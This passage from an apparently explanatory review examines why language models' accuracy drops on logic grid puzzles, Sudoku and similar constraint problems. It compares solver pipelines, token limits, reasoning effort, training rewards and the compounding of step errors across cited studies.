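They take these results as evidence that the models lack something other than time or instructions, but the token test is too limited to show this. Al-Negheimish and colleagues allowed reasoning models 64,000 tokens per answer, four times the highest limit in this test, and a search through hundreds of possible rules can easily use that many. Fesser and colleagues acknowledge that length limits also caused some invalid answers.

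The researchers gave a newer model, GPT-5.4, access to RDKit, a standard chemistry toolkit, and asked it to list the missing molecules. It found 9.4% of them, compared with 12.8% for GPT-5.2 without the toolkit. A larger share of the molecules it listed were correct, though. On problems that showed fewer than 20 molecules, 64% of its answers were right, compared with 41% for GPT-5.2. Both the model and the tools changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. The researchers generated the complete lists of molecules for marking with a different program, Surge, which GPT-5.4 did not have.

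These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Large inputs alone did not make the models fail, since they handled 900 numbers almost perfectly when the rule was simple. The same models were poor at discovering complicated rules and at naming every member of a large group, at least with the token limits in these tests. An experimenter could test whether the number of items in a step matters on its own by stating the rule in the prompt, using short numbers, and changing only how many numbers the rule combines. Even then, a model that adds the numbers one at a time in its chain of thought would never have to relate them all at once.

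Fesser and colleagues also report no human scores on REL. John (2026) writes in *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks* that the failures extend to tasks that are "relatively simple for humans", but few people could find 25 matching species among 50,000 letters of DNA without a computer. The human limit of about four variables comes from tasks designed to prevent people from working in smaller steps.

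The scores for the full set of tasks cover only the three models from late 2025, all of which now have successors. John says the researchers plan to train models on tasks with many interacting factors. If that training raised accuracy on new rules as well as familiar ones, the low scores would look more like a gap in training than a fixed limit on how many items a model can relate.

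## Do models misread the clues, or fail to combine them?

On logic grid puzzles, ordinary models mostly fail to combine the clues. When a model only translates each clue into a formal language and a solver combines them, most of the loss in accuracy disappears. Misreading still matters, because translation errors add up on the largest grids and reasoning models sometimes invent constraints partway through a long solution.

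The solver is a useful test because it never makes a mistake in combining clues, so it will find the right answer when a model reads every clue correctly but can't put them together. If the model misreads clues, the solver works from the wrong constraints and the answer will usually still be wrong.

*Logic.py* (2025) reports that a solver raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 24.9% to 91.4% on the 1,000 puzzles of Lin and colleagues. In He and Wang's *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025), GPT-4o scored 28.2% with a chain of thought and 71.7% when it wrote the clues as Python constraints for a solver. CodeLlama-13B, a much weaker model, scored 35.2% with a solver, which was higher than GPT-4o's score without one.

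### From clues to tool calls

Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues built a pipeline called NeuralExactCover (*From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, 2026). The model first rewrites the puzzle so that every value carries its category, which turns "cat" into `pet_cat`. It then writes a series of tool calls, requests for a program to run a particular function. The first call gives the number of houses, the categories and the number of clues, and each later call represents one clue. For "The siamese is next to the black one", the model calls `clue_property_next_to_property` with `breed_siamese` and `fur-color_black`. The model is instructed not to solve the puzzle.

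The program turns each call into a list of the ways in which the clue could be true. In the three-house puzzle with Peter, Arnold and Eric, the cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker. This can be true in two ways:

- The cook is in house 1 and the milk is in house 2.
- The cook is in house 2 and the milk is in house 3.

The clue that the milk drinker does not live in house 2 also leaves two options, milk in house 1 or house 3. The solver has to choose exactly one option for each clue without putting any value in two houses. Only putting the cook in house 2 and milk in house 3 satisfies both clues. This is an exact cover problem, because the chosen options must cover every clue and every cell of the grid exactly once.

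If the number of calls is wrong, or if the constraints have no solution or several, the program prompts the model for a corrected set. The prompt identifies the type of problem but not the faulty clue. A mistranslation that still produces exactly one solution passes this check. The check also depends on knowing in advance that there is only one answer, which is rarely the case when someone is planning a real timetable.

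### How much of the loss disappears?

Skaisgiris and colleagues compared their pipeline with *Logic.py* and with Logic-LM, a 2023 pipeline that received no feedback in this test. They also created ZebraExtreme, which contains 400 larger puzzles with seven or eight houses and five to ten attributes. The table shows puzzle-level accuracy in percent for three small open models from 2025.

| Model and method | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large | ZebraExtreme |
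|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct, unaided | 99.4 | 95.7 | 55.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| with Logic-LM | 95.3 | 87.1 | 74.5 | 66.0 | 6.8 |
| with Logic.py | 95.9 | 88.6 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| with NeuralExactCover | 98.4 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 88.5 | 46.8 |
| Devstral Small 2, with Logic-LM | 97.2 | 90.7 | 74.0 | 54.5 | 3.0 |
| with Logic.py | 96.6 | 93.9 | 93.0 | 77.5 | 6.5 |
| with NeuralExactCover | 97.5 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 60.0 |
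| gpt-oss-20b, unaided | 90.9 | 61.1 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| with Logic-LM | 84.4 | 81.4 | 64.0 | 45.0 | 40.5 |
| with Logic.py | 98.4 | 95.7 | 94.0 | 82.0 | 36.5 |
| with NeuralExactCover | 99.7 | 98.6 | 92.5 | 33.5 | 84.8 |

Mistral's Devstral solved 97.9% of Lin and colleagues' puzzles with NeuralExactCover. It solved the same number when the researchers turned off the feedback, so it translated almost every puzzle correctly on the first attempt. Devstral has no unaided score because of a parsing error.

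Translation also takes skill that very small models lack. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved 24.1% of the puzzles on its own and 2.2% with NeuralExactCover, while the 4-billion version improved from 52.7% to 84.9%.

The formal language also makes a large difference. Qwen3-8B solved 18.9% of the puzzles through Logic-LM and 88.3% through NeuralExactCover. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly low 22.9% for Qwen3-8B with Logic-LM. A low score with one pipeline is therefore weak evidence that a model misunderstands the clues, because the model may just be bad at that pipeline's notation.

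### The effect of the token limit

Skaisgiris and colleagues allowed 4,096 output tokens on Lin and colleagues' puzzles. This limit penalises reasoning models, since o1-preview used more than that on an average puzzle. Some of the unaided failures in the table are therefore probably unfinished answers, and fixing them counts towards the solver's measured gain.

The token limit also explains the strangest result in the table, which is higher accuracy on larger puzzles. With NeuralExactCover, gpt-oss-20b solved 33.5% of the extra-large puzzles but 84.8% of the even larger ZebraExtreme ones, which had a higher limit of 30,720 tokens. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-30B rose from 0% to 60.3%. Running out of tokens is a likelier explanation for this version's poor unaided results than the one Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest, that extended reasoning confuses it, because it overtook the "instruct"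 version when it had the higher limit and the solver.

Working alone, gpt-oss-20b scored 0% on ZebraExtreme puzzles because it reached the 30,720-token limit on every puzzle before giving a solution. The score therefore doesn't show what it would have answered.

GPT-4o's results are better evidence that combining the clues is the problem. Its reasoning on these puzzles is on average far shorter than any of these limits, and a solver still more than doubled its accuracy.

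### Why does accuracy still fall with a solver?

With NeuralExactCover, gpt-oss-20b solved 94% of the smaller ZebraExtreme puzzles and 71% of the larger ones. Devstral's solve rate fell from 67% to 50%. Some decline is inevitable if a model has a small chance of mistranslating each clue. A model that translates 99% of clues correctly, with independent errors, gets every clue right in 90% of puzzles with 10 clues but only 61% of puzzles with 50. In puzzles without spare clues, a single error usually prevents a correct solution.

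The solver can also cause a failure, because NeuralExactCover stops it after 120 seconds and counts the puzzle as failed. Skaisgiris and colleagues don't report how many ZebraExtreme failures came from this time limit, from unfinished output or from mistranslation.

He and Wang's results show how much the solver can matter. When GPT-4o wrote its constraints in Prolog, it solved at least 65% of the puzzles in every grid size with fewer than 8 million possible arrangements, but none in any size with more than 190 million. A program that searches inefficiently and runs out of time would explain such a sharp drop much better than translation errors would. With Python, accuracy declined gradually, from 100% on grids with two houses and two attributes to 75% with four of each and 12.5% with six of each. The same model might have done much better on the largest grids with a faster solver.

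### What goes wrong in the translation?

Few of the known failures come from misunderstanding a clue. Skaisgiris and colleagues examined the 21 puzzles from Lin and colleagues' set that Devstral failed. In six, the model wrote no tool calls. In ten, it made things up or left out a necessary call, such as the one that sets up the grid. In three, the solution was correct, but the program garbled it when converting it back into a table. The other two involved a clue whose meaning was unclear.

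One of those two puzzles has two houses and lists "cat" both as a pet and as an animal that people keep. Devstral took a clue about "the person who has a cat" to mean the animal, but the answer key is based on the pet. Skaisgiris and colleagues write that this made the constraints contradictory. However, the calls they print have a single solution, in which Eric owns the pet cat and Arnold keeps the animal cat. Feedback based only on contradictions or multiple solutions could not catch such a misreading.

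*The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a system in which one language model reads the puzzle while a second, linked to it, writes constraints for a solver. In 65% of the system's 248 failures, the second model used a name that did not match any declared name. Another 24% were unfinished, mostly on puzzles with five or six houses, and 9% had contradictory constraints. Because the model had identified the structure of the constraints correctly, the paper attributes the wrong names to a failure to connect words in the puzzle to their formal labels. NeuralExactCover avoids many such errors by replacing each name with the most similar declared one.

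Grid puzzles are unusually easy to translate into formal logic because they state every rule. On EntailmentBank, a set of science questions, GPT-4o scored 81.8% with a chain of thought but only 27.4% when He and Wang had it write Prolog. The proofs in EntailmentBank often rely on facts that the text doesn't state and that the solver therefore lacks.

### Errors in written solutions

Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues (2024) also looked for mistakes in the solutions that models write without a solver. In *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*, they gave 274 puzzles to five models. GPT-4 did best, with only 14 completely correct grids. The researchers classified every sentence of the solutions by whether its premise and its conclusion were right.

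The errors look more like failures to combine the clues than misreadings of them. In the most common errors, the model started from a correct premise but either drew a wrong conclusion from it or failed to rule out all the options that the premise excluded. Correct deductions clustered in the first half of the solutions and errors in the second half, where some sentences also built on earlier mistakes.

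GPT-4o did most of the classifying, and it agreed with human judgements on about 86% of the steps in a sample of 20 solutions. Most steps contain no error, so a classifier could reach 86% while missing many errors. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) applied a similar scheme to altered versions of famous riddles, and it agreed with people only 71% of the time. These percentages are too low to support fine distinctions between types of error.

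Reasoning models can also lose track of the information in a problem. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* with puzzles such as assigning shirts in four colours to eight party guests so that no two friends match. The prompt lists every friendship, and the model has to give a valid assignment or answer that none exists.

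In most errors, the model called a solvable puzzle impossible, and its written reasoning often included a friendship that was not on the list. In 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 such errors on a mathematical version of the task, the puzzle would have been impossible if the invented links had existed. The same was true of 15 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16 errors on the party version. It was true of only 17 of 143 errors by xAI's Grok 3 Mini at low reasoning effort on the mathematical version, so invented links do not explain all the errors.

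The models most often invented a friendship between the last two people, George and Heather. Heyman and Zylberberg therefore generated solvable puzzles that would become impossible if George and Heather were friends. Almost all the models made more errors on these than on comparison puzzles with the same number of friendships. Adding some friendship would also make each comparison puzzle impossible, but not necessarily the one between George and Heather. This is good evidence that the invented friendships cause errors and are not just a by-product of a confused explanation.

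These errors make results from solver pipelines harder to interpret. In a pipeline, the model reads each clue once and writes it down. A model that solves the puzzle itself has to return to the clues many times over thousands of tokens, and may alter one along the way. With a solver, the model no longer has to combine the clues or reread them, so the pipeline's success can't show which of the two was harder.

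### Checking each step as the model writes it

A solver can also check a model's deductions one at a time. Ali and colleagues trained small models to write each step in both English and formal language. A solver then checked whether each step followed from the clues, contradicted anything, or added something new.

Qwen3-4B solved 61.4% of the puzzles when it was rewarded for correct answers and consistency, and 73.7% when it was also rewarded for new conclusions. Without the added reward, its failed solutions averaged 49 steps, with 6.8 contradictions per 100 steps. With it, failed solutions averaged 9 steps, 99% of the readable formal steps were valid, and contradictions fell to 0.5 per 100 steps. Successful solutions averaged 22 steps, so many of the remaining failures may be solutions that stopped too early. They could also be misreadings, because the solver relies on the model's own translation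 of the clues, and a step that follows from a mistranslated clue still counts as valid.

In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a program to check each deduction while the model was solving the puzzle. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, stated one deduction at a time, such as that Alice has the cat. If the deduction conflicted with earlier ones, the program rejected it. Otherwise, the program crossed out the options that the deduction ruled out. In a second version, the program also gave hints by naming an undecided cell with the fewest options left. Haiku solved 28 of 35 small puzzles from Lin and colleagues' set with checking alone and 34 with both checking and hints.

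On six other puzzles, each run three times, Haiku reached a correct solution every time with hints but no reports of contradictions, and 72% of the time with checking but no hints. In the failed runs, it kept going without making progress. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is identifying what to work out next.

However, the program did some of the deduction itself. It filled in about 60% of the values automatically, and in the published example a hint states the answer, that red is the only colour left for Alice. The program also accepted any claim consistent with earlier claims, even if the clues didn't support it.

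The comparison with unaided reasoning is even less reliable. Haiku reportedly solved none of the 35 puzzles with a chain of thought, including nine with only two houses and three attributes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older but larger model, solved every puzzle of that size in He and Wang's comparison. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that their program did not correctly read a newer Sonnet model's unaided answers, and a similar fault may explain Haiku's score of zero.

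## Does more thinking remove the drop?

More thinking moves the drop to larger and harder problems but has not removed it. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on Yang and colleagues' deep questions rose from 24% to 98% when they switched reasoning on. But in October 2026, three leading models with reasoning set to high failed 32% to 56% of a set of very hard Sudokus. Harder puzzles also take far more tokens, and in some of the failures the model never finished its answer.

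### What do the written steps add?

A chain of thought lets a model test assumptions as well as record intermediate results. For example, the model can suppose that Peter lives in house 2, find that this leaves nobody for house 1, and go back to rule out that assumption. Hard puzzles may need many such tests, some nested inside others.

A model that must answer immediately can't write any of this down. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to fill in Sudoku grids without writing any reasoning. For each number of blank cells, they trained a separate copy on 1,000 puzzles and tested it on 256 others.

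| Blank cells | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids entirely right (%) | 98.6 | 97.7 | 84.1 | 78.6 | 55.9 | 8.7 |

All-or-nothing scoring explains only part of this drop. If errors were independent and each blank had stayed as easy as in the 16-blank grids, the model would have solved 31% of the 32-blank grids. Another copy of the model, trained on very hard Sudokus with about 56 blanks, solved none.

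*Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) compares direct answers with written reasoning on tasks built from logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The accuracy of direct answers fell towards chance or zero almost as soon as the tasks grew. Ordinary models that wrote out some steps did better, but their accuracy still declined on XOR. Reasoning models stayed nearly perfect and wrote more in proportion to the size of the task. They could evidently solve these tasks, so the results don't show how well they perform when a problem needs a long search.

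When a language model backtracks in writing, its abandoned steps stay in the text, and it has to ignore them from then on. A conventional solver restores the earlier state of the grid when it abandons an assumption. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), a study of visual Sudoku puzzles, gives an example from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote "My step 20 was wrong. Let's go back to step 19" and later started over. The model reported that no row, column or box contained a repeated digit, but column 6 of its final grid had two 2s. *AdaC-GRPO* recommends letting a program store the grid, check every placement and do the backtracking.

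### How high are the scores with more reasoning?

Skaisgiris and colleagues report that the best score in the official ranking for Lin and colleagues' 1,000 grid puzzles is 91.7%. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved it in early 2025 at its high effort setting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model from 2024, had solved 36.2%. The strongest models now fail too few of these puzzles for the benchmark to show much about where they start to fail.

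Harder puzzle collections leave more room for improvement. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 types, including Sudoku and puzzles that involve shading cells or drawing a loop. Each puzzle has one solution, and the model must give a complete list of moves. GPT-5.2's results at different effort settings were as follows.

| Reasoning effort | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
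|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved (%) | 0.3 | 2.3 | 9.3 | 20.7 | 27.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 improved similarly, from 0.3% without extended thinking to 27.3% with it. Nearly all of these models' success on the puzzles therefore came from reasoning, but even with it they failed to solve almost three quarters of them.

Like the number of clues, the number of moves in the solution was a weak predictor of how often models solved a puzzle, explaining only 9% of the variation. How much a file-compression program could shrink the list of moves explained 39%. Waugh suggests that compressible solutions contain repeated patterns that a model can reuse in other parts of the grid.

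Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, show how accuracy and the amount of thinking change as puzzles get harder. They used 21 types of grid puzzle at four difficulty levels, with five puzzles of each type per level. The table gives the percentage solved and the average number of tokens written.

| Level | GPT-5 solved | GPT-5 tokens | DeepSeek V3.2 solved | DeepSeek V3.2 tokens | Kimi K2 solved | Kimi K2 tokens |
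|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 83.8 | 4,154 | 77.1 | 7,695 | 77.1 | 10,602 |
| Human easy | 69.5 | 10,180 | 53.3 | 20,633 | 56.2 | 29,714 |
| Human normal | 58.1 | 17,274 | 44.8 | 27,038 | 41.0 | 43,751 |
| Human hard | 5.7 | 19,862 | 0.0 | 36,787 | 1.0 | 61,307 |

All three models wrote more and solved fewer puzzles at each successive level. GPT-5 solved 6 of the 105 hardest puzzles. Kimi K2 used two to three times as many tokens as GPT-5 but did worse at every level.

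Berdoz and colleagues also broke the open models' written reasoning into individual claims and used language models to trace which ones led to the solution. Longer texts tended to contain more checking and side work per claim the solution needed, with a correlation of 0.53. The exact correlation is uncertain because only 75.5% of a sample of 200 inferences passed a strict manual check.

The best evidence on models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, comes from Davis and colleagues. They used Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark of puzzles selected because they require long chains of deduction. In April 2026, they gave 200 of these puzzles to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which solved none. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of a set of 50, GPT-6 Astra solved 68% and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 44%.

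Some of that improvement may come from how the models were tested. The April models also solved none of 200 mazes and none of 200 Snowflake Sudokus, a variant with hexagons in place of square boxes. The October models solved 96% to 100% of the Snowflake puzzles, although their set excluded the easiest kind, which the April set included. A low token limit or a formatting problem could explain a score of zero on 600 problems of such varied difficulty. The appendix gives no token limit or effort setting for the April runs.

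### Which failures are wrong answers?

A model fails a puzzle if it gives a wrong grid or runs out of tokens before giving one. In October, Davis and colleagues allowed each model 100,000 tokens and one hour per puzzle. These are the results for the 50 hard Sudokus.

| Model | Solved | No answer | Other failures | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 | 14 | 9 | 50,794 | 1.02 |
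| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 6 | 10 | 28,336 | 1.42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22 | 11 | 17 | 18,797 | 0.19 |

Claude's 14 answers are missing because it reached the token limit each time. The two OpenAI models' missing answers ended in provider errors, sometimes after as long as 52 minutes. Leaving out the missing answers would raise the scores to 75% for Claude, 77% for GPT-6 Astra and 56% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These scores are too high, because puzzles that use up the limit are probably harder than the rest, but they show that Claude and GPT-6 Astra may be closer in ability than their original scores suggest.

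More tokens would not have fixed the wrong grids. Twelve of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, four of GPT-6 Astra's and three of Claude's broke a basic rule, for example by repeating a digit in a row. Checking a completed grid for repeated digits is much easier than solving it, so these models either didn't check or didn't check reliably.

Missing answers were even more common at the highest effort setting in Pencil Puzzle Bench, where 35% of GPT-5.2's requests failed before returning anything. Waugh suspected a server time limit because all of these failures came after one to four hours. GPT-5.2 answered 27% of all requests correctly, or about 42% of those that returned an answer.

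A token limit can almost completely hide a model's ability. *Darmok* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models sometimes ran out of tokens before completing championship cryptic crosswords. Raising the limit to 65,536 tokens on the three hardest puzzles stopped this, and 268 of 270 answers were then right. Cryptic crosswords depend more on wordplay than on strict deduction, so the score is only weak evidence of how well models solve deductive clue puzzles.

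A higher token limit doesn't always help. In tests by Fesser and colleagues, quadrupling the limit raised accuracy by no more than about three points. On the long Prolog proofs of Al-Negheimish and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed many of the deepest problems while using less than a third of their token limit on average.

### When does a model stop thinking harder?

*Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) studies this with a puzzle called Tents. The solver places one tent beside each tree, horizontally or vertically. No two tents may touch, even diagonally, and the numbers at the edge show how many tents go in each row and column. The paper's prompt includes this small example.

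| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Tents in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | | tree | | 2 |
| Row 2 | | tree | | | 0 |
| Row 3 | tree | | | | 0 |
| Row 4 | | | | | 1 |
| Tents in column | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |

Row 4 needs a tent, and its only cell beside a tree is in column 1. Row 1 needs two, and its only cells beside a tree are in columns 2 and 4. Placing these three tents completes the puzzle.

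Tents puzzles are useful for this question because a conventional program can solve them in time proportional to the number of cells. A model that followed the same method would need only about twice as much text for a grid with twice as many cells.

On the puzzles they solved, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini used tokens roughly in proportion to grid size. But none of the four models tested solved a grid with more than 100 cells. o3-mini's token use peaked at about that size and fell on larger grids. Estermann and Wattenhofer call the decline a possible "frustration" effect. They did not see it in the other three models, but *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a similar decline for o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on other puzzles.

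One possible explanation is that training rewards correct answers, so a model gains nothing from writing a long solution that will probably be wrong. This is hard to check because OpenAI does not publish o3-mini's full reasoning. At the high effort setting, o3-mini solved grids of up to ten by ten, but it also wrote more on small grids that it could already solve at lower effort.

The models date from around the start of 2025, and the whole experiment cost about $80, so the exact size at which they failed can't be used to predict where current models will fail. GPT-5 showed a milder version of the pattern in the tests by Berdoz and colleagues. Its token use rose by only 15% between the "normal" and "hard" levels, while its accuracy fell from 58% to 6%.

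### Can longer thinking make the answer worse?

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that longer answers to logic grid puzzles were less accurate. They used 200 puzzles, ranging from five houses with five attributes to eight houses with eight attributes, and asked for a single fact in each, such as the position of the designer. Nine reasoning models each answered every puzzle five times, and the researchers ranked those five answers by length to compare their accuracy.

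Harder puzzles can't explain this, because every puzzle contributes one answer to each rank. But the extra length may be a result of mistakes instead of their cause. A model that places someone in the wrong house early on will run into contradictions and keep writing as it tries to resolve them. The answers fit this explanation. In the shortest ones, the model worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest it tried one arrangement after another and questioned deductions it had already made.

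In a second experiment, Gema and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by telling the models how much to think, from not at all (where possible) to a large budget. Accuracy rose with the budget for several models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, and showed no clear trend for five of the nine. Claude Opus 4's accuracy dipped at intermediate lengths before recovering. These results are evidence against length itself causing the drop. They don't support limiting how long a model thinks about a grid puzzle, although an unusually long answer is a warning sign of error.

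Token limits may have contributed to the first result by cutting off some of the longest answers before the model reached a conclusion. Gema and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning and estimated that the largest puzzles need 6,400, or 100 for each of the 64 cells. That estimate assumes the model follows no wrong lines of reasoning. o1-preview averaged more than 5,000 tokens on the smaller puzzles of Lin and colleagues.

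Only the puzzles up to seven by seven contain distractors (irrelevant clues), which complicates comparing them with the eight-by-eight puzzles. o3 improved with a larger thinking budget only on the eight-by-eight puzzles, possibly because it used some of the extra thinking on distractors in the smaller ones.

### Can training remove the drop?

Training on puzzles greatly raises accuracy, but the largest puzzles remain hard. Ali and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A solver scored each deduction as well as the final grid.

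A deduction counts as "novel" if it follows from the clues and adds something to the steps already accepted. In the three-house puzzle, "the milk is in house 3" is novel. A later statement that the milk is not in house 1 is not novel, because it follows from the earlier step and the rules of the grid. Repeating the clue that Eric drinks milk does not count as novel either. "Peter does not live in house 1" counts as a contradiction.

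The total reward is

$$R = 0.25f + 0.6a + \frac{1+a}{2}\,(0.4n + 0.3c - 0.15x).$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the whole grid is right and 0 otherwise. The score for correct formatting is $f$, the score for novel steps is $n$, the score for steps that agree with the final answer is $c$, and the penalty for contradictions is $x$. The part in brackets applies only if the model has translated the clues into a consistent set of constraints. If each score has a maximum of 1, a correct solution with ideal steps earns 1.55. A wrong one with equally good steps still earns 0.60, so the model learns something from a good attempt that fails.

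Ali and colleagues trained four small models on 250 of the puzzles from Lin and colleagues and tested them on 700 others. The table shows puzzle-level accuracy in percent. The first two columns of results use the better of two prompts.

| Model | Before training | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.9 | 38.6 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.0 | 67.3 | 73.7 |
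| Phi-4-Reasoning | 18.7 | 49.0 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 70.9 | 77.9 |

For all but the smallest model, most of the gain came from rewarding answers alone. Rewarding the steps added another 6 to 15 points.

Part of the first gain may come from the models learning to finish their answers within the 8,192-token limit. Before training, Qwen3-4B got 24.0% of the puzzles right and also 24.0% of the cells. Wrong grids usually still have a good share of correct cells, which would have raised the cell score above the puzzle score, so many of the model's failures were probably unfinished answers.

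The trained Qwen3-4B solved 91.5% of the small puzzles, 88.8% of the medium ones, 78.3% of the large ones and 20.4% of the extra-large ones. It solved only one of the 60 puzzles with six houses and five or six attributes, although its training set included extra-large puzzles. Only 17 of its 113 extra-large failures lacked an answer, so responses cut off by the length limit don't explain the drop on their own. Training under that limit may still have led the model to keep its reasoning too short for puzzles of that size.

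A network designed for one kind of puzzle can do far better. Davis and colleagues mainly study a network with 800,000 parameters, about a thousandth as many as the small language model they trained on Sudoku. For each cell, the network keeps a list of the digits still possible. It crosses digits off, guesses when it gets stuck, and starts again when it finds a contradiction. After training on 1,000 puzzles, it solved 99.99% of the 422,786 test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. It is not a language model and can't read written clues, but its results show that a neural network can learn to solve these puzzles if it has a reliable record and a way to search.

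Even this network got worse on puzzles much larger than those in its training set. A version trained on Snowflake Sudokus with four to six hexagons solved 99% of puzzles with seven hexagons, 94% with eight, 78% with nine and 50% with ten. A version trained on six to eight hexagons solved 99% of puzzles with ten. Clark and colleagues' RuleTaker models showed the same pattern when trained one level deeper. If the pattern holds for language models, developers can make the drop start at larger puzzles by training on larger ones, but a high score within the training range doesn't guarantee a high score beyond it.

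### What does it cost to reach larger problems?

Claude Opus 5.5 solved all of the Snowflake puzzles, using an average of 3,797 tokens and 8 cents per puzzle. On the hard Sudokus, it used 13 times as many tokens and solved about half. Including failed attempts, each solved Sudoku cost about $1.90 with Claude Opus 5.5, $2.10 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.43 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Letting the model check its moves with a program can raise accuracy, but it costs still more. In Pencil Puzzle Bench, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort solved 20% of 84 puzzles in a single attempt and 56% when it could repeatedly check its moves with a program that identified the broken rule. These checked attempts cost an average of $9.74 each. A conventional solver had already solved every puzzle in the collection.

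*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how the limit moves as models grow. The study tested five versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, with up to 70 billion parameters, on more than 4,000 problems each. The success rate fell roughly exponentially with problem size $n$:

$$P(n) \propto e^{-n/s}.$$

Success falls more slowly when $s$ is larger, and $s$ was larger for models with more parameters. Doubling $s$ would let a model handle problems twice as large with the same success rate, but that rate would still approach zero as the problems grew.

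The length of correct answers also grew roughly as a power of problem size, and larger models needed about as many tokens as smaller ones for the same problem. The study covers one family of models, all much weaker than those of late 2026, so the formula may not hold for newer ones. If it does, longer thinking and larger models will keep extending the range of problems a model can solve, but larger problems will require longer and more expensive answers.

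## Why does accuracy fall?

Accuracy falls for several reasons, and the main one depends on the model and the puzzle. A model that answers immediately is limited to the computation in one pass through its network. Reasoning models mostly avoid this limit, but small errors accumulate over their long solutions, they don't search enough to solve some puzzles, and they learn methods in training that work only on short problems.

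### Do small errors multiply?

Suppose a solution takes $k$ steps and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent and the model never corrects one, the whole solution is right with probability $p^k$.

| Chance of getting a step right | 8 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% | 37% |
| 95% | 66% | 19% | 0.6% |

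A hundred steps is realistic, since Bogaerts and colleagues' ten puzzles took between 83 and 122. All-or-nothing scoring multiplies the chances of getting each cell right in the same way, but here the steps lead to a single answer, so compounding can lower accuracy even when a question asks for only one value.

The formula predicts that success falls exponentially with the length of the solution, which is roughly what the study of five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models found. It also predicts that small gains in reliability matter a great deal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run drops to one half:

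$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step has the same chance over 693 steps. A test with short problems would barely distinguish the two models.

Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. If a model with 95% accuracy per step corrects four out of five of its errors, its accuracy per step rises to 99% and its success rate over 32 steps rises from 19% to 72%. Models have chances to catch their errors in grid puzzles because a wrong placement usually leads to a contradiction eventually. Errors can also depend on one another, and if they cluster in a few solutions, more solutions are error-free than the formula predicts.

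Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. They named one word on every turn, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total without writing any reasoning. The model never had to decide what to do next, so it could fail only by carrying out a step incorrectly.

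All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the runs went on. Part of this decline came from the longer text, and the rest came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers replaced more of the earlier totals with wrong ones, accuracy on the hundredth turn fell further. This happened even in very large models that were almost perfect when the earlier totals were all correct.

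The strict measure counts a run as a failure after one mistake, so mistakes that lead to more mistakes cannot explain how soon the first one occurs. They affect recovery, because a model that has made one mistake becomes less likely to get the following steps right. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show this effect, and their accuracy on the hundredth turn stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong.

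Reasoning models also managed far more steps in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of numbers each model could add with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5 added the numbers one at a time, it made about one error in 10,000 steps.

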